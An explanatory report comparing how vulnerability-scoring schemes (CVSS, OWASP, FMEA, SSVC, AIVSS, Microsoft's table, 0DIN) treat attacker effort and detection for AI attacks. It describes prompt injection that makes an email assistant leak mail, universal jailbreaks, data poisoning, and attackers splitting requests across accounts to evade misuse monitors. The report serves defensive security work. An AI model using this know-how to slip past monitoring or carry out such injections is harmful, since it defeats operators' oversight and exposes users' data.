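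The improvement is real, but even in the harder test, attacks were a thousand times more common than in the base-rate example. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, a service with a million conversations a day would also wrongly refuse 15,000 of them.

Six testers spent two months attacking the monitor, which unexpectedly flagged ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts built up across sessions. People who develop jailbreaks tend to reuse variations on the same idea, even after switching accounts. If an operator compares attempts across sessions and accounts, q rises as the attacker continues, and a new account doesn't give the attacker a completely fresh start.

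The chance that an attack is noticed depends on which requests the operator can link together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that a monitor covering many conversations helped, but that attackers who split up their requests could still often defeat it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that favourable results come from tests in which the monitor sees all the relevant history. Its own tests compared one group pooling its answers with several unrelated users, while keeping the visible traffic the same. No monitor can tell those cases apart from the traffic alone, so an operator would need other evidence, such as verified identities, before closing the accounts.

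This kind of monitoring can also detect an attack too late to prevent harm. Brown and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets, dividing the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic later identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Such a detection would justify a lower severity grade only to the extent that it came before the harm.

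### How to test whether an operator notices

An unannounced exercise is the most realistic test. Managers authorise a team to attack the live service, using fake data where possible, without warning the people who monitor it. The team records when each step happens and later compares those times with when staff responded. This covers the whole process, including whether anyone reads the flags. But exercises are expensive, so they usually involve few attacks. If staff catch all 20 attacks in an exercise, the true share they miss could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

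Replaying recorded attacks through a copy of the production monitoring is much cheaper, and testers can add harmless sessions to measure the false alarm rate. By the rule of three, 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm show only that the rate is below about 0.1%. In the earlier example, half the flags would be real at a rate of 0.0009%, and showing that the rate is below that would take about 330,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. Replays also leave out the human reviewers and cover only attacks already recorded.

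Anthropic published replay results for its filters in 2025. On successful jailbreaks from earlier testing, the upcoming version blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the previous one. In another test, Anthropic trained a filter on variations of attacks from the first half of an earlier testing campaign, then tested it on attacks from the second half. The share that got through fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These figures measure how well the filters block attacks. Anthropic also planned to run its slower, after-the-fact monitoring on traffic from its bug-bounty programme, which would show how often it notices people who have already got past the filters, but the report includes no results from this.

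An outside reporter usually has to ask the operator afterwards what it noticed. The reporter can supply the accounts and times used, and the operator can check which attempts its systems logged, flagged and passed to a person. The answer is useful only if it separates alerts raised before the report from evidence found after it, since almost any log looks adequate once someone knows where to search. Operators also have a reason to make their detection look good, so the reporter should ask for the time of each alert.

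Bans complicate all these tests, because a tester who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for weaknesses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving accounts open, telling testers whenever they would have been banned, and adding a penalty to their recorded time for each ban. The penalty is the time a separate team needs to get a new account past the identity checks. For example, if a tester finds a jailbreak in seven hours but would have been banned four times, and each new account takes three hours, the recorded effort is 19 hours. This gives L in hours for that service. It doesn't capture the deterrent effect of being reported to the police, which the paper lists as a possible consequence.

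In an exercise, the testers know how many attacks took place, so they can calculate what share was noticed. Counts of banned accounts can't replace such tests. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 shows that the company catches and removes attackers, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

Tests also have to cover every route into the live service. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the company's August 2026 disclosure that its blocking filters had been off for contractors' chats for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of the disclosure, says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. A replay could have produced excellent results without revealing the gap, because the filters worked wherever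 they were switched on. Sending a harmless test prompt that the filters are set to block through each route every day would have exposed the gap within a day.

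## How general security scores count effort and detection

Security teams and engineers scored effort and detection long before anyone needed to grade attacks on AI. The main systems differ most in how they treat detection. It has no direct effect on the base score in CVSS, the usual scale for software weaknesses. OWASP's Risk Rating averages it with seven other factors, and failure mode and effects analysis traditionally multiplies its other ratings by it. Under the rules US federal agencies now follow, detection doesn't affect repair deadlines, but agencies must also search for intruders when they make some repairs.

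### The CVSS 3.1 formula

CVSS produces a base score from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns it, released version 4.0 in 2023, but many published scores still use version 3.1, including those for EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Version 3.1 adds a score for exploitability, which covers the attacker's effort, to a score for impact. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the effort part as

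exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The scorer chooses a value for each of the four metrics, and FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives each value a weight. Values that describe harder attacks have lower weights.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
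| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What kind of account the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

Impact depends on how much confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) the system loses. A high loss has a weight of 0.56, a low loss 0.22 and no loss 0:

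impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. For an attack that anyone on the internet can carry out without an account or a victim's help, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. If the attack also causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, impact is 5.87. The total of 9.76 rounds up to 9.8, which is in the "critical" band of 9.0 and above.

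Changing only the complexity from low to high cuts exploitability to 2.22 and the base score to 8.1, which is "high". If the attacker also needs physical access, an administrator's account and a victim's cooperation, exploitability drops to 0.12 and the score to 6.0. Effort can therefore take at most 3.8 points off the worst case, so a weakness with the greatest possible impact can't score below 6.0, in the upper part of the "medium" band, however hard it is to exploit.

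If a scorer finds no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, the score is 0, even for an effortless attack. This rule suits harmless software bugs but fits jailbreaks badly, because a model that explains how to make a weapon may have leaked no protected data and still be running normally.

The formula is also too coarse to record most differences in effort. Complexity has only two values, "low" and "high". Rating AISI's ten-minute jailbreak "low" and its seven-hour one "high" would separate them by about 1.7 points, but a jailbreak that took 700 hours would then get the same score as the seven-hour one.

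### Finding A and the two scores for EchoLeak

In Finding A, the invented prompt injection, one in four of the attacker's emails makes an office assistant send out its user's mail. The attack arrives by email and the attacker needs no account, so the vector is "network" and the privileges are "none". Scoring the leak as a high loss of confidentiality, with no other impact, leaves two judgements.

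| | User does nothing | User has to ask the assistant a question |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| High complexity | 5.9 | 5.3 |

One scorer could rate the complexity high because the attacker can't count on any particular email working, while another could rate it low because sending four emails takes little effort. Scorers could also disagree about user interaction if the assistant reads new mail only when its user asks for something. These choices move the same attack from "medium" to "high" even when the scorers agree on the facts.

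EchoLeak's two official scores, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), differ only because the scorers rated its impact differently. The scoring details in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* show that both scorers chose the easiest value for all four effort metrics.

Microsoft recorded a change of "scope", meaning that the harm reached beyond the vulnerable component into something under separate security control, and a low loss of integrity. The NVD recorded neither. When scope changes, the score uses a slightly different impact formula and the total is multiplied by 1.08. The scope change alone would raise the NVD's 7.5 to 8.6, the integrity loss alone would raise it to 8.2, and both together raise it to 9.3. Both views of scope are defensible, since Copilot is one product to its customers but draws on mail,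 files and other services that have their own access rules.

Microsoft's record also contains three optional "temporal" values, which describe the situation at the time of scoring. They state that nobody had shown working exploit code, that an official fix existed and that the vulnerability was confirmed, and their weights are 0.91, 0.95 and 1. Multiplying gives

9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1

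Microsoft's own values make EchoLeak "critical" by its base score and "high" by its temporal score. Neither score reflects how little the victim could see. EchoLeak would have received the same scores even if the email had set off an alarm on every employee's screen after the data left.

### What changed in CVSS 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, divides the old complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers only the security measures an attacker must get around, such as a defence that shuffles the layout of the computer's memory or a secret key the attacker must first steal. The new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that nobody intended as protection. In a race condition, for example, the attack works only if two events happen in the right order, so the attacker may have to try many times.

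This division makes some judgements easier for AI systems. A filter that looks for malicious prompts is a security measure, so having to evade it suggests high complexity. Finding A's one-in-four success rate looks more like an attack requirement, if it comes from the model's ordinary randomness. FIRST says that complexity does not depend on how long an attack takes or how many attempts it needs. Scorers also assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly, and they ignore how anyone found it. The 40 hours and $2,000 spent on Finding B, the hypothetical universal jailbreak, would therefore not affect its base score.

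Version 4.0 also dropped the formula. This was not because the formula had strayed far from expert judgement: NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* had put its average departure from the maintainers' opinions at only 0.13 points. In its place, the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values, which CVSS calls vectors, into 270 groups of roughly equal severity. The number comes from multiplying the levels of five features:

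- 3 levels for attack vector, privileges and user interaction together
- 2 levels for complexity and attack requirements together
- 5 levels for harm to the vulnerable system, including how much its owner depends on it
- 3 levels for harm to other systems
- 3 levels for exploit maturity, which describes whether attackers have the technique

Experts compared vectors representing the groups, and the designers used their answers to rank the groups from least to most severe. The designers drew on further expert opinion to set the boundaries between bands so that they matched those of version 3. They then spread the groups over the scores within each band and added a small adjustment that separates most vectors in the same group.

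Complexity and attack requirements share only two levels. An attack is at the easier level if it has neither obstacle and at the harder level if it has one or both, so a second obstacle doesn't change the score. For example, an attack that has to evade a filter and also needs several lucky attempts gets the same score as one that only has to evade the filter.

This can make effort almost irrelevant near the top of the scale. In FIRST's reference calculator, a remote attack that needs no account or user interaction and completely compromises the vulnerable system, but nothing beyond it, scores 9.3, or 9.2 if its complexity is high. In version 3.1, the same change lowered the score from 9.8 to 8.1, which moved the attack out of the "critical" band.

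Lower on the scale, effort still counts for more. With no special requirements, Finding A scores 8.7 if the user does nothing and 7.1 if the user has to ask the assistant a question. If the user does nothing but the scorer treats the finding's unreliability as an attack requirement, it scores 8.2.

Exploit maturity can affect the score more than complexity. It isn't part of the base score, because each organisation that uses the product is supposed to add it from current intelligence. The 9.3 above assumes that attackers are already using the weakness, which is the default when exploit maturity is unknown. The score falls to 8.9 if exploit code is public but there are no reported attacks, and to 8.1 if there is no public code either. Exploit maturity is the closest CVSS comes to counting the effort of discovering a technique, since the score rises once somebody publishes it. But an organisation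 that never fills in the metric will give a secret 40-hour technique the same score as one in daily use.

### Where detection appears in CVSS

Neither version's base score has a metric for whether anyone detects the attack. FIRST's only relevant mention of logging is in its definition of integrity, which includes cases where poor logging lets a user deny having done something. A scorer could therefore grade the missing Copilot audit records as a weakness in their own right. Assuming the insider needs an ordinary account, version 4.0 gives 5.3 for a low loss of integrity and 7.1 for a high one. But the definition doesn't raise the scores of other attacks that the missing records make harder to detect.

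An operator can account for detection indirectly, because CVSS lets an organisation change the base values to reflect protections in its own environment. If a monitor reliably cuts off a leak after a few messages, the operator could lower the rating for confidentiality loss from high to low.

Leaving detection out of a published base score is reasonable, because the company publishing the score can't know who reads each customer's logs. It becomes a problem when the same company runs the system and assigns the score, as AI developers often do, because that company can find out who reads the logs.

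### OWASP's Risk Rating

OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology includes detection directly. A grader scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9 and averages them. Higher scores mean a successful attack is more likely. Four factors describe the attackers and four describe the weakness. The last column gives plausible scores for Finding A.

| Factor | Scale | Finding A |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | 1 for none, up to 9 for professional penetration testers | 3, some technical skill |
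| Motive | 1 for little or no reward, up to 9 for a high reward | 4, a possible reward |
| Opportunity | 0 if attackers need full access or expensive resources, up to 9 if they need neither | 9, none needed |
| Size of the group | 2 for developers or administrators, up to 9 for anonymous internet users | 9, anyone can send an email |
| Ease of discovery | 1 for practically impossible, up to 9 if automated tools exist | 7, easy |
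| Ease of exploit | 1 for theoretical, up to 9 if automated tools exist | 5, easy |
| Awareness | 1 for unknown, up to 9 for public knowledge | 4, hidden |
| Intrusion detection | 1 for active detection, 3 for logged and reviewed, 8 for logged but not reviewed, 9 for not logged | 8, nobody reads the log |

The average is

(3 + 4 + 9 + 9 + 7 + 5 + 4 + 8) / 8 = 49/8 = 6.1

Likelihood is low below 3, medium from 3 up to 6, and high at 6 or above, so Finding A is just inside the high range. The grader averages a separate set of impact factors in the same way. A leak that embarrasses the company and breaks privacy rules without threatening its survival might average 4.5, which is medium impact. A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into an overall severity.

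| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

Finding A is rated high severity. If the employer starts reviewing its logs, the detection score drops from 8 to 3, the average becomes 5.5 and the severity falls to medium. The risk would stay the same, though, because the log entry for this attack looks like any other. OWASP's scale has no score for an attack that is logged but looks normal.

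Detection can change the average by at most one point, because its eight-point range is averaged over eight factors. It therefore affects the final grade only when the other factors put the finding near a boundary between grades. OWASP allows organisations to weight the factors, and counting detection twice would raise its maximum effect to about 1.8 points. The right weight depends on the attack, since log reviews help little against one as fast as ShadowLeak.

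The skill scale measures how skilled the likely attackers are, so a more capable group raises the likelihood. A grader can easily misread it as the skill the attack requires, and would then give the highest score to the attack that the fewest people can carry out.

OWASP's impact factors include loss of accountability, which ranges from 1 if investigators can fully trace the attacker to 9 if the attacker is completely anonymous. Missing logs can prevent defenders from noticing an attack and from identifying the attacker, so a grader could raise both the likelihood and the impact for the same gap in the records.

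### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers gave detection much more influence in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method for listing the ways a product could fail and deciding which to address first. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A detection rating of 1 means that tests or inspections will almost certainly catch the problem before the product reaches a customer, and 10 means that they almost certainly won't. The traditional result is the risk priority number:

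risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Detection can change this number tenfold, as much as severity can. The table shows the consequence for two invented faults in a car.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| A piece of dashboard trim rattles | 2 | 5 | 8 | 80 |

A company that acted only on products above 100 would address neither, and one that worked down a ranked list would have no reason to address the brakes first.

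Multiplying the ratings is doubtful because they are only ranks. The formula treats a detection rating of 4 as twice as bad as a 2, but nobody has shown that it is. Moving a rating from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while moving it from 9 to 10 raises the product by only 11%. The thousand possible combinations of ratings produce just 120 different products, so very different failures often get the same score.

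In 2019 the car industry associations AIAG, in the United States, and VDA, in Germany, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the product with a table of action priorities. They made the change because equal weighting can give very different combinations of ratings similar numbers. The table puts most emphasis on severity, then occurrence, then detection. It makes the brake failure a high priority and the rattle a low one. Its entries for the most severe failures, rated 9 or 10, are as follows.

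| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Detection doesn't change the priority here if the failure is common or almost never happens, but in between it can move the priority all the way from low to high. This is better than multiplying because engineers can inspect and argue about the decision in each cell.

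Security teams can't safely copy the values, though. Suppose an operator rates Finding C, the invented data poisoning attack, as 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence (few people can write to the training data) and 9 for detection, which gives a high priority. If the operator begins checking the data before training and lowers the detection rating to 3, the priority falls to low. That might be sensible for a faulty weld, which does not respond to inspection, but a person planting documents can learn what the inspectors look for and write something else. FMEA also treats occurrence and detection as separate ratings, but an attacker may choose a method because it is hard to detect, so a poor detection rating is a reason to raise the occurrence rating.

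### SSVC and the US federal deadlines

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a recommended action instead of a number. An analyst reaches the recommendation by answering a few questions about a vulnerability in a decision tree. An earlier tree from CISA, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had five questions. According to SecurityWeek, they were whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, what harm it could do to essential work, and what harm it could do to people.

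CISA made a similar method compulsory for civilian federal agencies on 10 June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive, bases the deadline for each repair on four questions:

- Is the vulnerable system exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give partial or total control of the system?

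Press coverage and practitioners described this as a move away from CVSS, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that SSVC formally replaced it. The directive's own background section explains the four questions without naming either system. The link to SSVC is clear all the same, because CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* presents the rules as an SSVC tree and takes the definitions of automation and technical impact from SSVC. (CERT/CC is the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that developed the method.)

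A 2019 directive, BOD 19-02, gave agencies 15 days to fix flaws rated critical under CVSS on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix those rated high. A separate directive, CISA (2021), set deadlines for flaws that attackers were exploiting, whatever their score. The 2026 directive combines the two approaches, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities.

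The table condenses the 16 possible combinations of answers. "Check" means the agency must also examine the system for signs that an attacker has already got in.

| Known exploitation | Publicly exposed | Control gained | Deadline if not automatable | Deadline if automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial or total | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
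| No | Yes | Total | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

The new rule counts attacker effort mainly by whether the attack can be automated. If an attacker has to do part of the work by hand for each target, an exposed flaw that gives total control has a deadline of 14 days instead of 3. Under the 2019 rules, high complexity could at most lower a score from 9.8 to 8.1 and extend the deadline from 15 days to 30. The new rule is a better guide to the effort each use takes, because automation determines how easily an attacker can repeat the attack. But because the test is yes-or-no, it treats an hour of manual work the same as a month.

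Automation doesn't change the deadline in two situations. The agency has three days if attackers are already exploiting an exposed flaw that gives total control, and 14 days if they are exploiting a flaw that gives partial control of an unexposed system. The rule makes sense in the first case because actual attacks are better evidence than an estimate of how hard they would be.

Detection does not affect the deadline, but it is part of the response. The "check" applies to the flaws most likely to have let someone in already, since repairing a flaw does not remove an intruder who has used it. None of the four questions concerns the agency's own monitoring, so an agency that reviews its logs daily has the same deadline as one that keeps none. This is a cautious choice for a rule covering many organisations, because an agency could otherwise get more time by overstating how well it watches its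 systems.

The directive is meant to concentrate effort on a few urgent repairs. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The short deadlines will still be hard to meet. CISA officials cited a Verizon report that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue during 2025, with a median time of 43 days.

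Agencies must meet the new timelines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules, which may extend the approach to hosted AI products. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the timelines aggressive and close to unrealistic. It also notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using before CISA adds them to the catalogue. Both gaps matter for AI because developers often can't completely remove a weakness to jailbreaks, and the catalogue identifies flaws by CVE number, which a jailbreak may never receive.

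EchoLeak did receive one, and its public record includes answers to three SSVC questions: no known exploitation, automatable, and partial impact. Agencies had nothing to patch because Microsoft fixed the service itself, but the case shows how the rules would apply to an assistant that an agency ran on its own. Under the 2019 directive, if the assistant counted as internet-facing, the agency would have had 15 days to fix the flaw based on Microsoft's score of 9.3, or 30 days based on the NVD's 7.5. Under the 2026 directive, that disagreement about scope and integrity would have no effect, but the deadline would depend on whether the assistant counted as exposed. CERT/CC defines an exposed system as one that untrusted people can access through a public network. A stranger can't log in to an employee's assistant, but can put instructions in front of it by sending an email. The deadline would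 be 14 days if an analyst counted that as access, and 60 days otherwise.

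## Scoring systems for AI products and agents

CVSS and the other general methods were not designed for AI agents, so several organisations have written their own rules. OWASP adds ten questions about the agent to a CVSS score, Microsoft looks up the outcome of an attack in a short table, and 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores how widely a technique works. Attacker effort has limited influence in the first two and none in the third, and detection difficulty has even less influence overall.

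### OWASP's formula for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is still a draft. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security company Spektion still listed it as the current version in mid-2026.

The system assumes that an agent's abilities multiply the harm an ordinary flaw can do. In OWASP's example, a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor.

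A grader first scores the flaw under CVSS 4.0. Scores from version 3.1 aren't accepted, so a grader would have to rescore EchoLeak, whose official scores use that version. The grader then scores the agent on ten factors, giving each one 0 if the characteristic is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is unconstrained. The last column below shows the scores for Finding A, the invented prompt injection by email. They are based on the assumption that the assistant sends mail without asking for approval, has no tools beyond mail, and keeps no memory between sessions.

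| Factor | What earns a full point | Finding A |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production or critical systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad tools with high authority | 0.5 (reads and sends mail only) |
| Language | Plans and uses tools directly from natural-language prompts | 1 |
| Context | Makes decisions from broad signals about its surroundings | 0.5 (the mailbox only) |
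| Non-determinism | Varies widely in behaviour, with weak guardrails | 1 (obeys one email in four) |
| Opacity | Gives little visibility, so nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 (logs the action, not the reason) |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 (memory within a session) |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0 (always acts as its user) |
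| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |

The factors add up to 5. Two more inputs complete the score. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. If B is the CVSS base score, F the factor sum, T the threat multiplier and M the mitigation factor, then

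uplift = (10 − B) × F/10 × T

AIVSS score = (B + uplift) × M

Finding A has a base score of 8.7 if the user does nothing. With OWASP's default values of 0.97 for T and 1.00 for M, the result is

uplift = (10 − 8.7) × 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.63

AIVSS score = (8.7 + 0.63) × 1.00 = 9.33, which rounds to 9.3

OWASP uses the same bands as CVSS, so the finding moves from "high" to "critical".

### Attacker cost in AIVSS

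Attacker cost enters mainly through the CVSS base score, and the formula then weakens its influence. If k stands for F/10 × T, the score before mitigation is

B + (10 − B)k = 10k + (1 − k)B

AIVSS multiplies any difference between two base scores by 1 − k. For Finding A, k is 0.485, so about half the difference remains. If the attack has to wait for the user to ask the assistant a question, the base score falls by 1.6 points, from 8.7 to 7.1, but the AIVSS score falls by only 0.8, from 9.3 to 8.5.

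The effect is much stronger for more capable agents. One of OWASP's examples, an agent that directs other agents, has a factor sum of 9.5, which leaves 8% of the difference between base scores. On that agent, a flaw with a base score of 2 would receive 9.4 and one with a base score of 9 would receive 9.9. Both are critical, so neither the attacker's effort nor the harm recorded in the base score would change the severity band.

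Part of the uplift may also count the same harm twice. CVSS 4.0 has separate metrics for damage to other systems, and OWASP tells graders to include in them everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools and its contacts with other agents. The factors then add points for the same tools and contacts.

The non-determinism factor in AIVSS can raise a finding's score because the attack is unreliable. Finding A's CVSS base score falls to 8.2 if the scorer counts its unreliability as an attack requirement, but the same unreliability adds a full point to the agent's factor sum in AIVSS. If the assistant obeyed every malicious email and the grader scored it as deterministic, the factor sum would fall to 4 and the AIVSS score to 9.2, even though each email would be four times as likely to succeed. Unpredictable behaviour may well make an agent harder to secure in general, but to grade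 a particular finding, a grader needs the measured success rate, and AIVSS has no input for it.

The threat multiplier comes closest to measuring the effort needed to discover an attack, as exploit maturity does in CVSS, but it changes the score little here. Finding A scores 9.0 if no exploit is known and 9.4 if attackers are already using one. OWASP sets the default at 0.97 because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language and other AI agents can turn a description into a working attack. That is a good reason to assume that copying an attack takes little effort once a description exists. The software company Red Hat leaves current threats out when it rates flaws in the AI models it provides, so its rating stays the same if somebody releases an exploit.

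### Logging and monitoring in AIVSS

The opacity factor is the one input dedicated to visibility to the operator. It covers both the agent's logs and the traceability of its reasoning, so an agent that records every tool call but can't show why it made each one would probably get 0.5, however good the records are.

In Finding A, going from full traceability to almost none raises the score from 9.27 to 9.39, or from 9.3 to 9.4 after rounding. Opacity can add at most about a tenth of the gap between the base score and 10, so it has the least effect on the flaws that CVSS already rates as most severe.

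OWASP's worked examples give little guidance on scoring opacity, because all ten set it at 1. They also use the word in different ways. In one example, it means that investigators can't find out why an agent kept an administrator's credentials. In another, it means that a deepfake fools its victim, and in a third, that the agent can't tell where its own information came from. Only the first clearly concerns what an operator can see.

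A grader could also count monitoring under the mitigation factor, which affects the score far more. Partial mitigation lowers Finding A from 9.3 to 7.7, and strong mitigation lowers it to 6.3. The definitions of the three levels don't mention logs or monitoring, but OWASP says that protections should materially reduce exploitability or impact. A monitor that stops the mail from leaving would presumably qualify, while an unread log would not. Good monitoring therefore lowers the score by about a tenth of a point or by as much as three points, depending on which input the grader uses. A grader who uses both counts some of the monitoring twice.

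A more serious problem is that the mitigation factor caps scores regardless of harm. The score before mitigation can't exceed 10, so partial mitigation limits every finding to 8.3 and strong mitigation to 6.7. A finding with partial mitigation therefore can't be critical, even though "partial" includes protections that nobody has validated against realistic attacks. OWASP says elsewhere that graders should assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated protections, and graders would be wise to follow that stricter rule. Mitigation can also push the result below the CVSS base score, which OWASP describes as a floor. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

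OWASP gives missing records much more weight when they are the finding itself. In one of its examples, a development flaw leaves logs missing or wrong across several agents. Its CVSS score is 5.3, the same as for the missing Copilot audit records when their loss of integrity is rated low, and AIVSS raises it to 8.3. In a December 2025 survey, OWASP's contributors ranked untraceability among the less severe of ten agent risks, apparently because it does most of its damage after something else has failed. If so, missing logs should raise the scores of the attacks they hide, but the opacity factor barely raises them.

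### What the AIVSS decimals mean

OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, so they rank findings but don't measure the distance between them. It therefore tells graders not to average scores across findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. A difference that crosses a severity boundary, such as 6.8 versus 7.2, is still meaningful.

This advice covers only how people use finished scores. The formula itself adds ten ordinal ratings with equal weight and multiplies the sum, which assumes that the ratings are equally spaced, even though OWASP says they aren't.

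Following the advice to ignore the decimals also makes findings harder to rank. CVSS rates OWASP's ten examples as three critical, three high, three medium and one low. AIVSS rates seven critical and three high, so a team that ignored the decimals would have seven findings tied at the top. OWASP is working on SSVC-style decision trees to go with the scores, and these might separate findings that share a band.

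The largest increase, from 2.1 to 7.1, is for an attack that gradually changes an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP treats an increase this large as a sign that the agent's design is the main problem, and recommends restricting its autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the flaw. That is sensible for prompt injection, which developers can rarely eliminate. But a "High" rating is difficult to justify in this example, because the assistant has no tools relevant to the attack and CVSS rates the harm as low.

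### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft grades AI vulnerabilities with a table and no arithmetic. For prompt injection, the grade depends on what the attacker can do to somebody else and whether the victim has to act:

- The grade is critical if the attacker can extract another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any action by the user.
- The grade is important, one step lower, if the user has to do something, such as click a link.
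- The table lists attacks that only influence the model's output, but assigns them no severity.

The same grades apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker slightly changes a valid input, such as an image, so that the model gives a wrong output.

Finding A would be critical if the assistant acts on incoming mail by itself. If the user first has to ask the assistant something, the severity depends on whether ordinary use counts as interaction. EchoLeak suggests that it doesn't. Its victims only had to keep using Copilot, and TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports it as both zero-click and critical. On that reading, Finding A is critical in both cases, whereas its CVSS 4.0 score drops if the user has to ask.

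For attacks that use a model's answers to infer hidden information, the grade depends on how sensitive the information is. Copying a model whose weights are confidential is graded critical, while reconstructing confidential training records is graded important. Both are graded low if the information is already public. The attack must also be accurate enough, so one that does little better than guessing doesn't count.

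Microsoft's 2023 announcement of the scheme, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, but the current version says it isn't one. The 2023 version also covered poisoning of models and training data. The current tables have no row for either, so Microsoft would have to grade Finding C under one of its other classifications or decide at its discretion.

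In 2023, Microsoft treated harm that reaches only the attacker as out of scope. A jailbreak usually fits that description because the attacker sees the forbidden answer, although the attacker may then use it to harm others. Microsoft now reviews such reports as content issues, which it classifies as in or out of scope without assigning a severity. Finding B, the invented universal jailbreak for cyber attacks, could therefore be in scope and have no severity. One content category covers answers that significantly reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed for harmful activities. This refers to the effort the model saves the attacker, which is a capability gain, rather than the effort needed to bypass its safeguards.

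Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, but it publishes no scale for this and no rule for how far it can change a grade. An injection that works every time and one that works once in a thousand attempts both start at critical. The tables also leave out detection, although a victim who has to click something has a chance to become suspicious. The scheme's main advantage is that a reporter can predict most grades from who is harmed and whether they had to act.

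### 0DIN's score for jailbreaks

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* covers the attacks for which Microsoft has no grade. It scores a jailbreak technique from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × retargetability + 0.30 × fidelity)

Each of the four inputs runs from 0 to 1:

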